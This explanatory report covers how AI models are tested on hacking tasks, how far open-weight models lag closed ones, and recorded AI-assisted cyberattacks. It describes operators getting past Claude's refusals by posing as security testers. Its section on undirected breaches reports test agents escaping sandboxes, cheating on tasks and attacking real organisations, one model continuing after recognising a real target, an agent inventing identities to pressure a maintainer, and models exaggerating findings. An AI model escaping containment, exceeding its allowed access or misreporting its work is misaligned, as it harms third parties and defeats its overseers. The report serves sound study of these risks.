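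AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. One range imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and its 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

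Combining both kinds of test, AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for their best performance. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with DeepSeek.

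The results on the short tasks also show that safeguards on one company's model can limit access to a capability for only a few months. OpenAI applied its High cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, and four months later anyone could download a model with similar scores.

AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The gap measures only how long ago closed models had the skill that open models have now. If an open model in June matches the level closed models reached in February, the gap is four months, but open models might not reach the April level by August.

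Early test results suggested that advanced cyber capabilities might take longer to spread. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32 percent on ExploitBench in tests by CAISI, while leading US models averaged about 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.3 then closed much of the gap to Mythos Preview. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), although the two organisations ran the test differently. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), also compares GLM-5.3's exploit-building to that of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than five months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out.

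GLM-5.3 is further behind closed models on broader measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that its score on an index of cyber skills from the research group Epoch AI matched those of closed models from six to seven months earlier. It completed only 3 of 13 multistage attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular, though that was the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). None of these figures measures the gap in biology.

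### Distillation

A company distils a model by sending it many requests and training another model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival that does it without permission can copy some of the model's ability without stealing the weights, and the copy does not include the original developer's filters and account checks.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of others. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies had drawn billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models over millions of requests. Moonshot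 allegedly used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Z.ai allegedly collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. The agencies advise US developers to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, but a large volume of copied text doesn't show how much of a model's skill came from it. Some details are also doubtful. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but GPT-5 wasn't released until August 2025.

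Whether distillation transfers hacking skill is disputed. A White House memo from April 2026, quoted in Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026), said that distilled models appear comparable to the original on selected tests but don't match its full performance. Lebovic replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier model. Kimi K3's weak exploit scores fit the memo better. GLM-5.3's gains are harder to interpret because Z.ai also trained the model directly on cyber tasks.

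### The dispute over open weights

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models in American business. They found that the models were already widely used but hard to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Smalley (2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The committees compared the trend to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

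The committees' chairmen also write that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their main published evidence is Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. This comparison supports the claim for building exploits, but Barry's estimate suggests that Chinese models are still roughly six months behind in cyber skills overall.

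The main argument against releasing the most capable weights is that nobody can recall them if a model later turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards, even before anyone removes them. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models it tested.

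Supporters of open weights point to benefits that hosted models cannot fully match. AISI warns of the irreversible risk, but it relies on open weights for some of its own safety research and notes that users can count on the model not changing. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, and argues that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. Supporters also cite competition. The House committees concede that US developers offer no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers want, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models. Companies in the debate have commercial interests, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to hosted models and Z.ai gains users by giving its weights away.

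Delaying the release of a model's weights is a possible compromise. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. Two weeks is short if defenders need months to fix the vulnerabilities the model can find. A longer delay would give them more time, but only until another developer released an equally capable model.

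## Tests of AI models on hacking tasks

Deciding which models to restrict requires a way to measure how well they hack. Testers give models self-contained puzzles, have them attack simulated networks, and compare people who have AI with people who don't. A completed attack on a simulated network is stronger evidence of danger than a high score on puzzles. But the simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones, because most have had weak security and nobody watching for intruders.

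### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the organisers hide a string of characters, called the flag, inside a program or small system with a security weakness. The player must find and exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. Hackers have competed at such puzzles for decades. The format suits AI testing because a computer can check the answer and testers can repeat a task as often as they like.

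AISI sorts its nearly 100 short tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Apprentice tasks require one to three years in cybersecurity, and expert tasks require more than ten. AISI reports that models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and about half by the end of 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

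Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives slightly later AISI figures for the expert tasks, 71.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score moved by more than four points between the two reports, so GPT-5.5's lead of less than three points is weak evidence that it is better at these tasks.

These puzzles leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. Ghanem's 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* listed their lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defenders' monitoring. The player also knows that a weakness exists and roughly where to look, which a real attacker often doesn't. The security firm Irregular found that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. Its *CyScenarioBench* concludes that tests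 of single tasks "underestimate operational risk", but the failures it describes suggest that they overestimate it, since a model that can't join the steps together is less dangerous than its puzzle scores imply.

Capturing a flag also shows only that the model got the answer, not how. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model can raise its score without using the skill being tested if it finds a copy of the flag that the organisers accidentally left accessible. Cheating is hard to distinguish from skill in hacking, because finding routes that the designer overlooked is a large part of the job. Testers therefore have to read the records of successful runs as well as count the successes.

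### Two simulated networks

AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether models can carry out an attack from start to finish. For each range, experts set up a network of virtual machines with a chain of weaknesses, so that each step gives the attacker what the next one requires. The model receives standard hacking tools and works without human help. It starts with a foothold inside the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

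The Last Ones, which AISI also used to compare open-weight with closed models, is a 32-step attack on a company network with four sections. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must map the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and take software apart to learn how it works. The steps fall into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Testers record how far each run gets, so they can compare models that never finish. The other range, Cooling Tower, is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers and equipment that run machinery in a plant.

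*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of both ranges, covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens per run, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. The best single run, with a larger budget, completed 22 steps.

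That run covered 69 percent of the steps but a smaller share of the work, because the remaining ten steps take longer on average. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack and about 6 hours, or 43 percent of that time, for the part the model finished. In later publications, AISI estimated 20 hours for the whole attack, so these figures are rough.

Models did much worse on Cooling Tower. The most recent ones completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run got past the third.

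Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59 percent. The relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6, for example, averaged about 16 steps at 100 million tokens, roughly six more than at 10 million. If the pattern continued, it would average about 22 steps at a billion tokens. AISI did not test budgets above 100 million, but saw no sign of progress levelling off.

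An attacker can raise the token budget with money alone, without any extra skill. AISI calculated from advertised prices that a 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A test that stops at a low token budget can therefore miss what a patient attacker would achieve for less than $100.

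### The first completed attacks

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. It failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the part of the range with ordinary computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

AISI then tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 in an earlier AISI result covered in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

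Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26 to 88 percent, which overlaps heavily with the first. The change over time is much clearer. None of the seven models released up to February had finished either range, but by May two newer models had finished at least one.

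Two versions of the same model can also differ meaningfully in capability, as the results for Mythos Preview suggest. If a developer tests an early version and then keeps training it before release, the released model may be more capable than the one tested.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

Researchers also track progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take over them. They call this length the model's time horizon. To calculate it, they give the model tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its successes and failures. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* describes the method, which comes from METR, a research non-profit that applied it to software engineering. One way to write the curve is:

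P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k controls how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with an h of 60 minutes and a k of 1 has a 50 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and an 80 percent chance of completing a 15-minute one, so its "80 percent time horizon" is 15 minutes. AISI usually quotes the 80 percent figure, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

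In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which is about 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. The table illustrates both rates from a starting point of 16 minutes and is not a forecast.

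| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2^(12/8) = 2.8-fold | 45 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 2^(12/4.7) = 5.9-fold | 94 minutes | 9 hours 11 minutes |

Other evidence supports a rate near the faster one. METR's results imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks over the same period, and *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* estimates about 5 months for hacking, using five sets of tasks. AISI also tested whether any single model was driving its result by leaving out one model at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

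Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks can no longer show which. The longest takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. When a model hardly ever fails, the results don't show at what task length its success rate would start to fall, so the estimated horizon could be almost any large number.

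That limit of 2.5 million tokens per task is deliberately tight. It lets AISI compare old and new models on equal terms, but it understates what a recent model can do with more tokens. Without it, the success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. It is also uncertain how long the tasks take human experts. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the others, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. Errors in these guesses matter less for the doubling time than for the horizon itself. If every guess were twice as long as it should be, the correct horizons would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same. If only the guesses for long tasks were too long, AISI would overestimate how fast the horizon is growing.

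### RAND's tests with people and with agents

Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people perform a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. This makes the groups similar in skill, so a difference in results too large to be chance is probably due to AI. These studies are slow, and the models may be out of date before the results appear.

RAND gave capture-the-flag challenges to novices and to more technical people, some of whom had cybersecurity backgrounds. Participants had eight hours and could use the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND found no statistically significant uplift, meaning any difference AI made was too small for the study to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even with AI.

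Four RAND researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used plain instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do things that were recently beyond most technical users.

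The conclusion is plausible, but it is an inference, because the second round had no novices and no control group. The operators were researchers who already knew the challenges and may have recognised a stuck process sooner than a beginner would. In at least one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left behind on the same target, which gave the later run a head start. Sperisen and colleagues take this reuse as a sign that agents could exploit systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an attack.

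Still, these objections weaken the result without overturning it. A novice who can install an agent should do about as well as the agent alone, and hardly anyone in the first study solved the harder challenges, so the uplift on those could approach 100 percentage points. However, the comparison can't separate the effects of two changes. The models of April 2026 were better than those of August 2025, and they ran as agents that could try things, see what happened and try again, while the earlier participants had to carry every step between a chatbot and the target themselves. A trial that gave one group of novices an agent and another only the web would measure how much beginners gain.

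Sperisen and colleagues go further and suggest that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems (those whose owners haven't installed a fix for a known flaw) now or will be able to very soon. Amateurs used to need a skilled programmer to write the attack code, but an AI agent can now write it on demand. Capture-the-flag results support this claim only for machines that nobody is guarding. As the RAND researchers point out, the results also don't measure what the same agents do for defenders.

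### What a missing defender is worth

The main objection to all these tests is that no one actively defends the target. AISI's early ranges have no security staff and little defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In a well-run company, an intruder who set off alarms might lose access within minutes. AISI drew a narrow conclusion from the first completed attack, that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had a way in.

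How much a defender would change depends on the chance of detection at each step. Suppose a model always completes a 32-step attack if nobody interferes, and that each step carries the same independent chance of getting it noticed and thrown out. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

chance of completing the attack = (1 − chance of detection per step)^32

If each step carries a 1 percent chance of detection, the model still succeeds 72 percent of the time. Its success rate falls to 19 percent when the chance is 5 percent, and to 3 percent when it is 10 percent. So a model with a perfect score on an undefended range could have almost any success rate against a real company. A modest improvement in monitoring could also greatly reduce an intruder's chance of success, because the intruder has to avoid detection at every step.

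An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying more targets. At a 19 percent chance each, attacking ten similar companies would give an 88 percent chance of at least one success, and ten attempts would cost very little at the prices AISI paid for its range runs. The low rate would hardly deter attackers who don't care which company they steal from, but it would deter a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry, since a failed attempt may alert the target.

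The objection is also weaker for real networks that resemble the range. Many small organisations have no one watching for intruders at night, or at all. For them, The Last Ones may be unrealistic mainly because it starts with the attacker already inside. Rodriguez and colleagues criticised such gaps in coverage in 2025. They described cyber evaluations as ad hoc, with no systematic treatment of the phases of an attack, and proposed examining the whole attack chain to find where defences would help most.

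### Zero Energy

AISI addressed part of the objection with a much harder range called Zero Energy, which it spent five months developing with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many of the practices that security professionals recommend. The builders planted no weaknesses for the attacker to find, as they had in The Last Ones, so a model had to discover a route that they didn't know existed.

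AISI announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they finished (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The times and costs in the table come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
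| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is a small sample but enough to infer with 95 percent confidence that its true success rate on this range is above roughly 74 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed on the same range.

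AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgment that both models have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the level above "High" in the company's Preparedness Framework.

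The test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The mistake weakens the claim that the models beat a fully hardened network, though it doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert team time to notice something, but the fastest run was short enough to finish overnight.

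AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, as it usually does to measure the most a model can do. A member of the public who tried the same thing should meet refusals and filters. The result is therefore evidence of what someone could do after getting round the safeguards or stealing the weights, or once an open-weight model matched these models. AISI has also allowed internet access in its cyber tests, and in one case this, with the filters off, let agents act against real people and organisations.

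The NCSC still treated the result as urgent. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) describes the progress of frontier models as changing the risk calculation for every organisation. The NCSC also urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The advice makes sense even for companies with good monitoring, because an unaided model could, for a few hundred dollars, find a way into a range built to good standards and reviewed by the government's own specialists.

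### Open-weight models and live defenders

Open-weight models have now made the jump that Mythos Preview made in the spring. AISI had been unable to predict this in the summer. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot AI's newest open model with one that Anthropic had released in June. The two performed about equally on three new ranges, all with stronger security than the early ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, so the gap is still roughly the 4 to 7 months that AISI had measured before. Neither model could complete AISI's hardest range.

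AISI seems not to have published any results from a range where a security team responds to the attack as it happens. In April the institute said it was planning ranges with active monitoring, intrusion-detection software on each machine, and real-time response. Such ranges are harder to build than a hardened network, and their results are harder to interpret. Sperisen and colleagues note that they would cost more and that the outcome would depend on the defenders' skill. A model that beat a tired night shift might lose to a specialist team, and a defending team with its own AI might do better than either. Testers would have to vary the defenders as well as the models to measure how much protection a particular defence gives.

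## Recorded cyberattacks that used AI

Real attacks have features like working businesses, live defenders and intruders with their own aims, which most test ranges lack. But real attacks have no control group, and much of the public evidence comes from AI developers who found the attackers among their own users. Their records show that AI agents have carried out large parts of successful intrusions, but not how common such attacks are.

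### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers usually begin by learning what systems the target runs and which of them can be reached from the internet (reconnaissance). They then get in, often with a stolen password, a deceptive message (phishing) or an exploit. From the first machine, they look for more login details and move through the network towards something valuable. Finally, they steal data or damage systems, and some demand payment.

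Investigators have documented AI use at every stage of an attack, but far more often at some stages than at others. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

| What people used the model for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising malicious code | 65% |
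| Collecting data from compromised machines | 56% |
| Disabling or evading security tools | 55% |
| Moving from machine to machine | 6.5% |

Most of these people used AI to prepare their tools, and few used it to make decisions inside a victim's network, but this was starting to change. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of AI to build tools fell by 12 percent, while its use to look up accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher also rose, from 33 to 56 percent. This rise is harder to interpret, because Anthropic devised the rating and uses its own model to produce part of it, and because better detection may have found more serious cases.

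### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

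The operators had built a framework around the coding agent Claude Code. When a person entered a target, the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate by itself, and assigned them to several copies of the model. The operators also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, which bypassed its trained refusals until the sustained activity exposed them.

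Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the volume and speed of its requests, which reached several per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People still chose the targets and decided when to exploit a system, whether to use stolen logins and which data to take.

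Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operation. It exaggerated its findings, reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group mostly used free, standard security tools, and its main innovation was the framework that let Claude run them.

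### Attacks in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026 this way of working had spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated. One operation matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, focusing on Ukraine's government and the makers of military drones. The attackers stole email from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa.

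The Russian operation used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware until it evaded detection. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the attackers to build new ones. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", attackers could now replace tools faster than defenders can identify them.

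AI also helped criminals work faster. Anthropic disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate breached a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another attack, the intruders used one stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

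Some of the attackers had few resources. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026 and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations had two undergraduates among its members. Anthropic judges that a year earlier, campaigns like the activist's would have required many skilled operators. If so, AI now lets less capable attackers do more, but the judgement isn't based on a comparison group. The activist also had custom tools and a previously undocumented way into websites, and it is unclear how much of that skill came from Claude.

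Attackers now steal access to AI models. An attacker who takes a company's access key can run a model at the company's expense, and the activity appears under the company's name. The activist's campaign ran for a month on stolen keys. A Russian-speaking criminal operation attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

All of these attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Mythos and Fable models, which suggests that restricted access and stronger safeguards are working, unless some attackers have avoided detection.

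Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and accessed personal data, according to *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026).

### Fraud and phishing

The fraud cases in Anthropic's 2026 report include a network of fake dating apps and an online shop for stolen payment-card details. One group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole its customers' logins. The Russian espionage operation used AI workflows to register web addresses, send phishing emails and watch for victims who fell for them. A person stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions.

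Among the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, phishing fell by 8.6 percent between the two halves of the year. Criminals may have moved this work to cheaper models that Anthropic can't observe, rather than stopped using AI for it, because writing a persuasive email is an easy task for a language model.

Counts of accounts don't measure whether AI makes fraud more successful. That would take a controlled trial comparing responses to AI-written and human-written messages. Even if response rates were equal, AI could increase losses by making it cheaper to send more messages.

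### Breaches that no attacker directed

In July 2026 Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems that it described as "driven, end-to-end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder had gained access to some internal datasets and several logins, according to a company statement reported in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026). Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models were responsible. The models had also used exposed logins for four accounts at other services.

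OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the attack happened. The company was testing models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they exploited flaws in an internal service for downloading software, which let them get online and leave one another messages. They then searched outside services for solutions to their tasks, and at Hugging Face they used leaked logins and previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of servers.

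Much of this resulted from tasks that may have been impossible. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They made up 22 percent of all tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on their message board. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they continued because they had read online that the test would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

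OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they reached the internet without escaping the test environment.

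Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used logins from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. Anthropic (2026) revised that view in September, after finding a fourth case and rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. The model behaved almost the same when given clearer signs that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified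 continuing.

Training may be part of the reason AI models break into outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Before that training, the model did not misbehave as much. The result supports a link between rewarding a model for cheating and such break-ins, but Anthropic does not think cheating explains all of them.

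AISI also had an incident, in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case.

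The testers asked the models to hack only as part of an exercise, and no person wanted the outside organisations attacked, so none of this was misuse in the ordinary sense. Account bans and customer checks could not have helped, since the users were the developers and their own testers. Useful safeguards could have included sealed test environments, live monitoring, explicit limits and models that respect those limits. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that both companies' models seemed focused on their assigned tests rather than on independent goals. But OpenAI later reported that some of its agents had set their own tasks aside to gather logins and access for the group.

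The incidents are still evidence about misuse, because a criminal with the same models and no safeguards could order such an attack on purpose. Unlike a test range, Hugging Face had live defenders, who detected and stopped the intrusion, but only after the agents had taken logins from servers in four regions. However, the agents had pooled more computing power than many criminals could.

### What threat reports leave out

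Developers see only what happens on their own platforms, so their reports miss attackers who run open-weight models privately. Anthropic also chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and novel, and says they aren't typical. Such reports therefore can't show what share of all attacks involves AI.

Attribution has become less certain, partly because of AI. Investigators used to treat an attack's sophistication as a sign that a state was behind it, but Anthropic says this no longer works. Stolen access keys also make attackers harder to identify. Attribution in the Russian case has better support than most, because the language, targets and methods all point to the same origin, and Microsoft had separately published a report on one of the methods.

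Threat reports can also serve as advertising, because they suggest that a company's models are capable enough for spies to want to use. Anthropic was planning a stock market listing when it published the 2026 report (WDBO, 2026), and one critic complained that the company's statements "cannot be verified" (The National, 2026). This was a fair objection to the 2025 report, which named no victims and gave no technical traces that outsiders could check. The 2026 report includes such traces for several cases. It also describes failures that reflect poorly on the company, including requests that Claude first refused and then fulfilled when the user tried again.

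The record does not include undetected attacks, and the test incidents suggest how easily an attack can go unnoticed. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case, even though the company had the transcripts and the model had not tried to hide its actions.

### Old methods, less labour

Sceptics argue that AI has changed little because most attackers still rely on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software. The developers' own evidence supports the sceptics' description of these methods. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with compromised logins, and in its accidental break-ins Claude exploited weaknesses as basic as poor passwords. Familiar precautions therefore still work, and AISI's main advice after its own incident was to apply them thoroughly.

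Old methods of attack can do more harm when they take less labour. Anthropic found that criminals often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the AI to find the valuable data. Many poorly protected organisations may have escaped attack until now because nobody with the necessary skill had time for them. If AI is removing that limit, the number of successful intrusions should rise even if the methods stay the same. Figures from police, insurers and regulators would be a better test of this than AI developers' reports, provided that victims notice and report the attacks.

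## How AI finds software flaws, and whether attackers or defenders gain

Attackers often exploit flaws that already have a fix. AI models now find flaws much faster than people can fix them, and in 2026 they also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Whether attackers or defenders gain depends largely on how quickly fixes reach vulnerable machines.

### From discovery to installation

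A researcher who finds a vulnerability normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write and release a patch. Everyone who uses the software then has to install it. According to the May update in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), researchers by convention publish the details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after the patch is released, whichever comes first.

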